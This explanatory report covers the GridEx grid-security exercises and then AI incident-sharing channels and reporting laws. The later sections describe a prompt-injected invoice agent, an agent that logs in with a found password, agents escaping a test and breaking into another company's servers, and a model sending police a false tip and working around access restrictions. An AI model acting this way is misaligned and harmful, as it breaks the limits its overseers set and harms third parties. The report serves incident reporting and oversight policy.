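In 2025, the E-ISAC introduced two simpler ways to take part. Daniel Graham, who heads security and compliance at the North Dakota power cooperative Basin Electric, described them for other utilities in *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025). One of them, GridEx-in-a-Box, is a scaled-down version of the full exercise with two short scenarios, one about physical security and one about cybersecurity. Each has a shortened events list and a set of injects that the E-ISAC has already written. Planners pick the injects that suit their company's equipment and risks.

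The second option is a tabletop for utilities that are new to GridEx or have very little time. It consists of slides and notes for the discussion leader. Staff talk through who would do what but don't act out the response. The manager of a small cooperative could run it in a meeting room with the four people who would handle an attack. This tabletop is separate from the invitation-only executive tabletop.

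Both kits save most of the work of writing a believable scenario. That work is much the same for a utility with 40 employees as for one with 10,000, but the smaller utility has far fewer people to spare for it. Utilities can also use the kits at other times, so a company that was dealing with a real storm in November 2025 did not have to wait two years to run the exercise.

A company that works through a kit by itself can practise its own plan, but not working with other companies. The reliability coordinator gets no calls from other utilities, and no bulletin arrives prompted by a neighbour's report. In the invented example, the operator realised he was facing an attack only because the coordinator had heard from others. The full exercise remains the better test of whether companies can work together. The kits are a good way to prepare for it, and some small utilities would probably not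 exercise at all without them.

### Credit for taking part

Freedom to adapt the scenario also attracts participants. A utility that has just replaced its remote-access system can choose an attack that tests the new one, and it can avoid spending two days on equipment it does not own. But it may also avoid testing its worst weaknesses, because the planner who picks the injects works for the company and may not want to embarrass colleagues in front of their managers.

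Training credit and certificates give individuals their own reasons to join. System operators need regular training to keep their NERC certificates, and 274 of them applied for training credit after the 2015 exercise, along with 270 other people. In 2025, players with other professional qualifications, such as in IT or physical security, could register with SANS for a certificate of participation.

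Companies can count GridEx towards tests that the CIP standards already require, which can save them from writing their own scenario. CIP-008, which governs the reporting of serious cyber incidents, also requires companies to test their incident response plans at least once every 15 months. For lower-risk systems, CIP-003 sets the limit at 36 months. Graham told utilities that they could use GridEx, GridEx-in-a-Box or the simple tabletop to help meet these requirements.

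A company that tested its CIP-008 plan during GridEx in November 2025 has to test it again by the end of February 2027, several months before the next GridEx is likely to take place. It will need another exercise in between, and Graham suggested using the kits in these off years. The 36-month limit is easier to meet, since taking part in every GridEx is enough. The exercise also has to cover a cyber incident, so a utility that chose only the physical-security scenario from the box would get useful practice but would not have tested its plan.

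The link to compliance encourages companies to take part in GridEx, whereas fear of enforcement can discourage them from sharing reports of real incidents. A company can use its participation as evidence that it has met a requirement, and the attack is only simulated. An exercise can still expose a real lapse, such as a response plan that nobody has updated for years, so before the 2015 exercise NERC promised that there would be no compliance monitoring or enforcement action related to participation.

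## What the exercises found and what changed

When distributed play ends, planners at each organisation list what needs fixing. Jesse Sythe, who now manages GridEx for the E-ISAC, wrote such lists after coordinating the second to sixth exercises at a Connecticut control centre run by the utility Eversource, according to an interview by the security consultancy Gate 15 (2026). The lists generally stay inside the companies, but NERC publishes a report on the wider problems a few months later, with recommendations for industry and governments. Its report on GridEx VIII came out on 2 March 2026.

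The recommendations are not binding. Sythe's job includes following up on them, but he cannot order a utility to buy satellite phones or a federal department to rewrite its guidance. Progress therefore depends heavily on which organization has to act.

One of the quickest results followed GridEx III, the 2015 exercise. Utilities had long lent one another repair crews after storms, and executives at the exercise saw the need for a similar programme to restore computer systems after a major cyberattack. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a group of industry leaders, launched Cyber Mutual Assistance within a year. The executives could set up the programme themselves, without a new law. More than 130 organisations had joined by about the time of the 2017 exercise, according to Daily Energy Insider. The number of members does not measure how often they have used the programme, or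 how well it would cope if many utilities needed the same specialists at once.

### Emergency orders from the US government

One subject of GridEx VI, in November 2021, was how the energy secretary would use the authority to issue orders in a grid security emergency. An order lasts up to 15 days unless the government renews it. If a company has to break a reliability standard to obey an order, the law does not treat that as a violation.

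This protection could be very important if attackers had destroyed two transformers and an operator could keep a city supplied only by loading a third beyond its normal limit. She might hesitate to do so on her own authority. But a badly drafted order could cause damage. If the secretary told every power plant in the region to run at full output, the surviving lines might not be able to carry the power.

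The Department of Energy therefore needs advice from people who know the damaged system before it writes an order. It then has to get the order to the right control rooms. Operators there need a way to check that the order is genuine, because an attacker with access to a utility's email could send a false one. All this is harder if the attack has cut communications. In 2018 the department adopted procedures for issuing orders, but written procedures cannot ensure that officials and operators can reach each other.

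The energy secretary has since used an older power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which does not require the president to declare a grid security emergency. The secretary can use it, for example, to order power plants to run during an emergency. In September 2026, FERC announced a review that attributed the grid's strong performance in cold weather earlier that year partly to these orders.

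Officials and operators have thus had recent practice with real emergency orders. However, winter storms can be forecast, which gives the department time to consult companies and draft an order. An attack might come without warning, and the department might have to issue its first order before anyone had fully assessed the damage. The winter orders are encouraging, but they did not test the process under those conditions.

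### Backup voice and data links

The executive tabletop of GridEx VII, in November 2023, began with the loss of the data link between control centres. Afterwards, NERC recommended looking at ways to keep voice and data communications working in a crisis.

Backups can fail together. A utility may buy phone services from two companies and later discover that both use the same cable. A satellite phone avoids local cables, but it needs a charged battery, a clear view of the sky and someone at the other end with a working phone.

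Voice calls also cannot replace a data link. Suppose a control centre normally receives readings from 2,000 points on a neighbouring grid every few seconds. Reading them out at one every five seconds would take nearly three hours, and the first readings would be useless by the end. The two centres need either a second data link or an agreed list of the few readings that matter most.

The tabletop participants met again in late March 2024 and agreed on the recommendations. Manny Cancel, then head of the E-ISAC, told reporters that lessons were useless unless people put them into practice. Daily Energy Insider reported that the E-ISAC was preparing an action plan and that several companies had already begun to make changes. The follow-up included work on a directory of satellite-phone numbers and a backup for an emergency hotline, though some measures needed funding.

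A directory is cheap to produce, but someone has to keep it current. Equipment costs more. A utility that buys a backup link gets little from it unless its neighbours buy compatible ones, so each company may reasonably wait for the others.

The people running the grid and the executives dealing with government have also had difficulty communicating. Reliability coordinators know which lines and power plants are out of service. The chief executives on the coordinating council can ask the White House or the Department of Energy for help. If the two groups lose touch, the executives may ask for guards at one substation while the coordinators are more worried about another.

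The communications finding led to a review of the council's emergency procedures. The subject came up again in GridEx VIII, and NERC recommended that reliability coordinators and the council improve their communication processes so that they could keep coordinating in a large-scale emergency, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*. Revised procedures can specify who calls whom and what happens if nobody answers, but finding out whether they work requires a drill with the usual phones switched off, preferably late at night, when the first person on the call list is likely to be asleep.

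### Limits on stopping drones

In one GridEx VIII scenario, several drones attacked the switchyard at a nuclear power station and a separate transformer station. Unmanned Airspace reported that the damage led to extensive load shedding, in which operators cut power to some customers to protect the rest of the grid.

Utilities can watch the sky around their sites and learn what normal drone traffic looks like, but they have little power to stop an approaching drone. US aviation rules treat drones as aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration restricts interference with them, with very few exceptions. Kimberly Mielcarek of NERC told Utility Dive that utilities can act against a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late".

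Even detecting drones raises legal questions. Some detectors pick up the radio signals between a drone and its pilot, and a company's lawyers may worry that this breaks wiretapping laws. GridEx players wanted the various guidance from government agencies consolidated. The Department of Homeland Security had already published guidance on detection technology, but NERC thought companies still needed more clarity about which laws applied and what equipment they could use.

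Utilities can buy detectors and rehearse calling the police, but only governments can change the law. NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to work with industry to identify technology that companies can legally use and to explain what help companies could expect during an attack. It also asked for clear guidance on restricting flights over critical infrastructure.

The E-ISAC knew about this obstacle before the exercise. It had run a pilot of drone detection at substations and power plants, and reported in 2022 that only four federal agencies could legally intercept or otherwise stop a drone. PNNL, a Department of Energy laboratory, lists the E-ISAC's recommendations from the pilot, which include recording legitimate drone use, sharing data with law enforcement and holding a tabletop exercise every year. GridEx VIII showed players what the legal limit could mean during an attack, which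 may help the industry argue for a change.

In December 2025, the month after the exercise, the annual US defence law expanded domestic powers to counter drones. Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, an airspace security company, said it created a framework for state and local police to detect, track and stop credible threats. He expected it to make coordination between utilities and local authorities more practical, though his company stands to gain from greater demand for drone defences. The law cannot be credited to NERC's report, which came out three months later.

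More police powers would help only if officers could respond in time. If a utility detects a drone two kilometres away, flying towards it at 60 kilometres an hour, the drone will arrive in two minutes, so an officer with suitable equipment already has to be nearby. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, is seeking changes that would let companies intercept drones themselves.

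That proposal has risks. A utility might mistake a surveyor's drone for a weapon, a damaged drone could fall on someone, and jamming a drone's radio signals could interfere with other equipment. Melissa Swisher of the drone-tracking company SkySafe told Utility Dive that most incidents near critical infrastructure appeared to involve surveillance rather than direct attack. Allowing only trained staff at the most important sites to bring down drones would be easier to justify than giving every utility a general right to do so.

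### Recommendations that keep returning

NERC has drawn lessons about communication from GridEx for at least a decade.

| Exercise | What players found or NERC recommended |
|---|---|
| GridEx III (2015) | Communication was the most important factor in emergency response, within companies and with the rest of the industry, the government and the public |
| GridEx VI (2021) | Communication and coordination were key to the industry's success, and electricity and gas companies needed to work together more closely |
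| GridEx VII (2023) | The industry should look for ways to keep voice and data links working, and should coordinate better with federal governments |
| GridEx VIII (2025) | Reliability coordinators and the coordinating council should improve their communication processes for a large-scale emergency |

The 2015 finding comes from Daily Energy Insider, and the 2021 entry from NERC's *Operational Communication, Collaboration and Coordination Key to Industry Success during an Event*. Four similar entries over ten years suggest that the industry has not solved the problem. But a general lesson about communication in 2015 had become a recommendation about particular groups by 2025, so the industry may have fixed some weaknesses and then found others.

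The scenario also affects what players find. If planners cut the phone lines, players will probably report trouble with communications, even if their equipment is much better than it was two years earlier. The aims of the 2025 exercise included a review of backup communications, so it was partly designed to look for such trouble.

A repeated test would give a clearer answer. Suppose the E-ISAC disabled ordinary phones in every exercise and measured how many of 16 reliability coordinators the council could reach within 30 minutes. A rise from nine to 14 would be good evidence of progress, even if NERC still recommended improvements. If the number stayed at nine, a new contact directory would be much weaker evidence of progress. These numbers are invented. The test would cost little compared with the rest of GridEx.

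Coordination with the gas industry is another persistent concern. Many power plants burn gas, and some of the equipment that produces and moves gas needs electricity, so a failure in either system can spread to the other. According to HSToday, the scenario for the executive tabletop at GridEx V in 2019 was a combined cyber and physical attack on electricity and gas systems in the north-eastern United States and southern Ontario. Two years later, NERC recommended closer coordination with gas companies in both routine and emergency operations. Practising this coordination was again a goal of the 2025 exercise.

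Between those exercises, the industry had a real example in the Texas freeze of February 2021. Utilities cut power to some gas facilities to protect the grid, which reduced the fuel available to power plants. A utility can avoid repeating that mistake by identifying essential gas equipment before an emergency. But gas companies have to tell it which sites are essential, and NERC has no authority over those companies.

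Some requests have been easier to meet. After GridEx V, players asked for more cybersecurity exercises, and the organisers promised to look for more advanced training with the Department of Energy and its national laboratories. Ball told SecurityWeek that the rise in participation by small utilities and Canadian organisations in 2025 also followed recommendations in earlier reports. The E-ISAC runs GridEx, so it could make joining easier on its own, whereas the drone and gas problems require action by organisations it does not control.

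### How NERC judges the results

In 2023, the E-ISAC could not observe the exercise inside companies, so it relied partly on a survey, which 82 of the 252 participating entities (about 33%) answered. If a company's staff took two hours to find the right phone number, the E-ISAC would know only if someone reported it.

Such a low response rate leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 74 of the 82 respondents, or about 90%, said that GridEx had improved their emergency plans. The true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the other 170 entities agreed, to 97%, if all of them did. It would probably lie well inside that range, but no one could tell where from the survey alone. Companies that found the exercise useful may have been more willing to answer, and companies that did badly may have been too embarrassed to answer or too busy fixing problems.

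Even a complete survey would measure mainly what participants thought of the exercise. A planner can learn a lot and rate it highly, then return to a manager who refuses to pay for the new equipment. The E-ISAC could get a better measure by asking each company, six months after the exercise, how many of its planned changes it had completed, and checking a sample of the answers. NERC would have to keep the answers away from enforcement staff, or companies might plan only changes they were sure to finish.

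Officials generally speak well of GridEx. Representatives of NERC and the federal government said in 2022 that GridEx VI had helped the industry prepare for current threats, RTO Insider reported. Tim Kocher of the Department of Energy said past exercises had improved collaboration in the electricity industry "in a very tangible way", according to Utility Dive. They gave no measurements to support these claims. Their views deserve some weight because they see parts of the preparation that outsiders cannot, but they also help organise or support the exercises.

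The record of actual blackouts cannot show whether GridEx has helped prevent them. As of December 2025, no North American power cut was known to have resulted from a cyberattack, but none was known before the first GridEx either, so the count could not fall. Utilities' ordinary defences, the CIP standards and attackers' own choices could all help explain why it has stayed at zero.

### Research on emergency exercises

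Studies of training in other fields offer better evidence that practice can help, especially when people discuss their performance afterwards. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples totalling 2,136 people. In a debrief, participants go over what happened, what went wrong and what they would do differently. On average, debriefs improved performance by about 25% compared with control groups. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, so a typical person who had a debrief did better than about three-quarters of those who had none.

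Keiser and Arthur's (2021) later analysis of 61 studies found a slightly larger average effect of 0.79 standard deviations. This is encouraging for GridEx, which gives participants time to review their response. It also suggests that a company that plays for two days and skips the discussion may lose much of the benefit.

However, these studies mostly concern individuals and small teams, whom researchers can often test on a similar task soon afterwards. GridEx involves hundreds of organisations and takes place every two years, so some of the people who learned a lesson will have changed jobs by the next exercise. A team can also get faster at following its plan without discovering that the plan depends on a phone line another company has cut.

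Evidence from real emergencies is harder to collect. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident* (2020), Skryabina and colleagues surveyed and interviewed health workers who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017. Staff who had taken part in exercises beforehand felt better prepared than those who had not. This is closer to the question NERC needs to answer because the emergency was real. But the staff who felt better prepared may not have treated patients faster or better, and those who attended exercises may have been more experienced to begin with.

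The E-ISAC could run a stronger test with GridEx-in-a-Box, its kit for smaller utilities. Suppose 60 utilities wanted to use it. The E-ISAC could choose 30 at random to start immediately and ask the others to wait six months. Just before the second group began, it could give all 60 the same surprise scenario and time how long each took to find the right contacts, isolate the affected account and warn the E-ISAC. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference between them would probably be due to the exercise. Every utility would still get the kit, and the E-ISAC would learn whether its benefits lasted six months.

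### A comparison with winter storms

NERC and FERC have better evidence about recommendations that follow severe winter weather, because real storms test the grid every few years. At the worst point of the February 2021 freeze, the Texas grid operator had ordered cuts of about 20,000 megawatts, enough power for several million homes. Investigators found that many power plants and gas facilities had not been ready for the cold. In December 2022, another storm forced operators in the south-eastern United States to cut about 5,400 megawatts. Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, forced no such cuts.

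In its September 2026 review, FERC credited the improvement to recommendations from earlier storm reports and to the energy secretary's emergency orders. Some of those recommendations had become standards that require power plants to prepare for extreme cold. Enforcement staff can check whether a plant has protected its pipes and instruments from freezing, but they have no comparable way to make a government agency clarify its advice on drones after GridEx.

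The storm evidence has weaknesses too. The storms differed in temperature, duration and location. FERC helped make the changes it praised, and it is hard to tell from its review how much of the effect came from better preparation and how much from the emergency orders. But investigators could at least compare power plants' failures from one storm to the next.

NERC could learn something similar from smaller real events, such as a communications outage or an attack on a substation. After each one, it could compare how quickly recent GridEx participants and similar utilities that had not taken part contacted neighbouring utilities and restored service. The comparison would need care, because participants might already be better run. Over several years, NERC could still learn more about whether GridEx works from these comparisons than from another survey taken a few weeks after the exercise.

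## How AI companies share incident information now

No organisation does for AI what the E-ISAC does for the grid. Developers and deployers instead have several separate channels, the oldest dating from October 2024. Some are running, and others are only drafts or plans. California and the European Union also require certain developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, and New York will from January 2027.

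Three hypothetical incidents help show what these channels cover. In the first, an instruction hidden in an email causes a company's AI agent that handles invoices to pay a fraudster.

The second agent oversteps without anyone attacking it. Its owner asks it to find a delivery record on a supplier's website. The site blocks it, so it finds a password in an old file and logs in as one of the supplier's staff.

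In the third incident, a retailer's agent orders extra stock whenever a wholesaler seems to be running low. The wholesaler's agent sets stock aside for each order and lowers the amount it shows as available, which prompts the retailer's agent to order more. By morning the retailer has bought a year's supply. Both agents followed their owners' instructions, and neither company's records show an error.

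Power companies send the E-ISAC reports much like the first incident. The third is closer to a cascade on the grid.

### Channels for attacks and software flaws

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern". Sharing is voluntary, and only members see the information, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the members share.

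Only companies that develop leading models can join the forum, so a deployer whose agent had been hijacked could not report to it directly. The deployer could tell the model's developer, which could warn its rivals if the same attack was likely to work on their models. The agreement also covers some information besides attacks, so a developer could tell the others that its new model had become good at finding passwords. But that is information about what the model can do, and the other developers might still never hear that an agent had used a password to get into a supplier's system.

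MITRE, a not-for-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started its AI Incident Sharing scheme in October 2024 with more than 15 companies, including banks and security firms. Anyone may submit an incident. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the result with a group of trusted contributors. It considers people for this group after they submit an incident, which gives companies a reason to contribute. The E-ISAC's portal has no such condition. The scheme grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, and still focuses mainly on attacks.

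In January 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a playbook on sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with input from about 150 specialists. It explains how AI developers, providers and adopters can voluntarily send reports through an existing partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and what the agency may do with them. The playbook covers cybersecurity but not wider safety problems, such as AI systems that endanger people's health. Its value also depends on the agency having enough people to handle the reports, and in early 2026 CISA was still trying to replace staff it had lost.

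The newest federal channel is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI tools discover. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and the White House announced it in July. The Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA and the departments of homeland security and defence, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. AI developers and providers of essential services use it to share vulnerabilities they have found in their software and avoid duplicating work, as Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) explains. Officials said at the launch that it was already receiving reports and prioritising patches.

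Suppose an AI model scans a scheduling program that many hospitals use and finds a flaw that lets outsiders read patients' records. Whoever ran the scan can report the flaw through VINTS, a platform that the White House developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The people running the clearinghouse can then check whether anyone else has reported it, press for a patch and warn the hospitals. Akrites, a Linux Foundation project, does similar work for open-source software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI back it, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*.

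In these two schemes, AI is mainly the tool that finds the problem. The schemes have little to offer the owner of an agent that oversteps, because the supplier's website worked as designed and the password was genuine. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs on agents that use access they should not have: "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish." Krell added that agents behave differently from one run to the next, so other companies have no fixed signature to search for.

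Some incidents fit the old channels. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told CyberScoop that perhaps "phishing is still phishing" even when AI tools write the emails, but that AI threats might also prove fundamentally different and need new ways of sharing. The hijacked invoice agent falls in between. Other companies could block the fraudster's address, as they would after an ordinary fraud, but they would also need to know which wording fooled which model.

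### The planned AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI security. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the national cyber director's office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI companies would probably use it to share information about threats with each other and with the government, which could then warn other industries.

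Seven months later the government was still deciding what form the centre should take. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said in February 2026 that a draft memo with several options was circulating among agencies and that he knew of no launch date. He wanted to balance government and industry leadership and avoid duplicating what private groups already did. The centre does not appear to have opened since, so the government has yet to settle, at least publicly, who could join, whether members would have to contribute, and which officials would see their reports.

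An ISAC for a technology also needs a way to decide whom it serves. NERC has a register of grid companies, but nobody has a list of every business that uses an AI agent. If a bank's agent paid a fraudster, the bank might report it to the finance industry's ISAC, to the AI-ISAC or to both. The two centres would need to exchange reports quickly, or each could see only part of a pattern.

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report urging the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. The industry would then get access to federal services, and developers and data-centre companies would know which agency to call. But a hospital that uses an AI agent would still belong to the health sector.

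### A proposed exchange for agent incidents

While the government was considering its options, technology companies drafted their own proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 August it proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. By then the alliance had more than 120 members, including large deployers of AI such as Visa and Capital One, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

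SAFE would be open to developers, deployers, cloud companies, critical infrastructure operators and independent researchers. Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to report certain incidents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the incidents as those in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't be there. Members would also report certain near misses and keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions, actions, passwords and permissions.

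The overstepping agent clearly qualifies because it got into the supplier's system without authorisation. Its owner could not withhold the report by arguing that the agent meant no harm. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", even when an agent believed it was in a simulation. This means nobody has to settle what a model was trying to do before warning the supplier.

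The proposed deadlines are:

- notice to affected organisations as soon as possible, with 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data
- a confidential first report to SAFE within four business days
- a preliminary public account within 30 days, where appropriate
- an update on repairs within 90 days

SAFE would analyse the reports, look for recurring failures and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) adds that SAFE might publish tests and detection rules that any company could reuse. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". The public account would go further than anything the E-ISAC asks of its members. But a company might write a frank confidential report in the first week and then let its lawyers cut the public one to a few sentences.

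Krell expected near misses to be the most valuable reports. If an agent tries three old passwords and all of them fail, nobody outside the company will hear about it. Another company running the same agent could have an old password that still works.

The plan's largest weakness is that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined the alliance when it published the draft. Deployers could still report on agents built with those companies' models, but they would not know about incidents during a developer's own tests, which is how the break-in at Hugging Face began. Cybersecurity Dive said it was unclear how widely companies would adopt the guidelines.

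SAFE also remains a proposal, and it does not appear to have begun taking reports. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, was still inviting comments on the draft in September. Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation about a month after it began, so that no single company would control it.

### Reports from outside researchers

Researchers who work for neither a developer nor a deployer often find problems first but have trouble telling everyone affected. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) found that many never report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection. Others tell only one developer, although the same flaw may affect several.

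The work of reporting is a further deterrent. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards will often work on others, so a careful researcher might need to tell a dozen organisations. Filling in all their forms could take a day or more, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The initiative examined 12 reporting systems and found that they were hard to find, required different information and did not connect with one another. It has built a tool to make reporting easier, and Longpre and Appel have proposed a coordination centre that would send each report to the companies concerned. A power company, by contrast, can reach its whole industry with one call to the E-ISAC.

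### What the US task force has discussed

In October 2026 a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, began work on federal reporting by developers. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to answer a wide range of questions about AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027.

Emil Michael, the defence department's technology chief and a vice chair of the task force, is responsible for building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders had told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The leaders did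 not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

Late disclosures prompted the warning about delay. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other developers disclosed further incidents in which agents had escaped their limits, often weeks or months after they happened. Some companies disclosed incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

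The task force met again on 12 November. Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies, emergency services and other critical organisations to report vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 Act already protects some of this sharing.

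The meeting produced no rule and no new legal protection, as EconoTimes reported in *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A subcommittee is working on incident reporting and response. Banks and power companies would mostly report attacks by outsiders, whereas developers would also have to report what their own models had done. Leniency is harder to promise to a developer whose model carried out an attack than to a company that was attacked.

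*As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no visible role in the task force. Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without CISA, which already has relationships with many of them and helped plan the AI-ISAC. If the Pentagon's system for developers, the Treasury's clearinghouse and the AI-ISAC all go ahead separately, a company may have to decide which of them to tell about an incident.

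### What the law requires

The reporting laws apply to far fewer companies than the voluntary channels. The table shows the main duties as of early December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Since 1 January 2026 |
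| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
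| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers of AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national authority that supervises the market | Postponed to December 2027 or later |

EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay the rules for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice defines reporting an incident "without undue delay" as reporting it within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A developer that has not signed the code must still report incidents but has more room to argue about timing.

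Under SB 53, a developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
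- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

New York's definition largely follows California's, so in both states most kinds of reportable incident involve somebody getting hurt. The fourth kind is the exception, and it is the only one that could cover a near miss. It also covers what a model does without any attacker, which is notable for a reporting law.

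But the fourth kind is narrow. The overstepping agent used a password it shouldn't have, but it did not deceive its developer, and the incident involved only one supplier's delivery records, which is far from catastrophic. Even the incident in which OpenAI's agent broke out of a test and attacked another company might not qualify. Nobody was injured, so the duty to report would depend on whether the model had deceived OpenAI, whether the test was meant to provoke that behaviour, and how much evidence the event gave about the risk of future catastrophes. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about all three.

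The EU's definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions as well as attacks. It covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice adds serious security breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. The EU's list is broader than California's, but with a few exceptions it covers only harm that has already happened.

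All these reports go to governments, and none of the laws requires a developer to warn its competitors or its customers' competitors. California's office must publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year from 2027. If a developer discovered a new kind of deception in February 2027, other developers might not read about it until 2028, and then only in general terms. Officials can share information sooner, but the laws do not create a watch team like the E-ISAC's to do it.

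The counts are also likely to be low, as they are under CIP-008. A year with no reports in California would be good news about deaths and catastrophes but would provide almost no information about how often agents exceed their permissions.

### Where each of the three incidents could go

The table shows how each channel and law would apply to the invented incidents, based on their published descriptions. Some entries are judgements, because several of the bodies involved have published little about what they accept.

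| Channel or law | Status | Hijacked agent | Overstepping agent | Escalating agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Running | Yes, through a member | Perhaps, if it reveals a worrying capability | No clear place |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Running | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| CISA's playbook | Published | Yes | As a security incident at the supplier | No clear place |
| Gold Eagle | Running | Only if software was flawed | Only if software was flawed | No |
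| AI-ISAC | Planned | Probably | Undecided | Undecided |
| SAFE | Draft | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| California and New York laws | One in force, one from January | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | No, unless the harm is serious | No, unless the harm is serious | No, unless the harm is serious |

Most of these channels are for attacks and software vulnerabilities. SAFE is the only one whose published rules clearly make a model's own unintended behaviour reportable, but it is not running. Michael's system for developers may also cover such behaviour, since the task force has been pressing companies about escaped agents, but the government has not published the system's rules.

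A company could report the overstepping agent through an existing channel by describing the incident from the supplier's side. The supplier saw a stranger log in with a staff password, which is an ordinary security incident. CISA or an industry ISAC would accept that report and might warn others to cancel old passwords. But the warning would leave out what matters to other users of the same agent, which is that it looks for passwords when a website denies it access.

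None of the channels has a clear category for the escalating agents. SAFE's draft comes closest, because it would accept reports of agent misbehaviour and would examine the tools, people and suppliers around a model as well as the model itself. But neither agent in the example entered a forbidden system or revealed a secret. The retailer might blame a bad forecast, the wholesaler might be pleased with the sale, and each company would probably conclude that its own agent had worked properly.

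Someone would have to compare the two companies' records to see the loop. The E-ISAC can do this for a suspicious login because several utilities send it the same network address. Here, the retailer's records would show large orders and the wholesaler's would show falling stock, with no obvious shared detail to match them by. If the agents ran on models from different developers, each developer would also see only half of the exchange. The operators of a reporting channel for such failures would need to request reports of surprising results even when no rule had been broken, and record which other companies' agents were involved.

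## What candid sharing among AI companies would require

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while Anthropic was running an automated test on live websites. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They later found that their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable".

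Two days later Anthropic described this case and several others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their tool for opening webpages. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal. It notified the government agencies involved, briefed the White House and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

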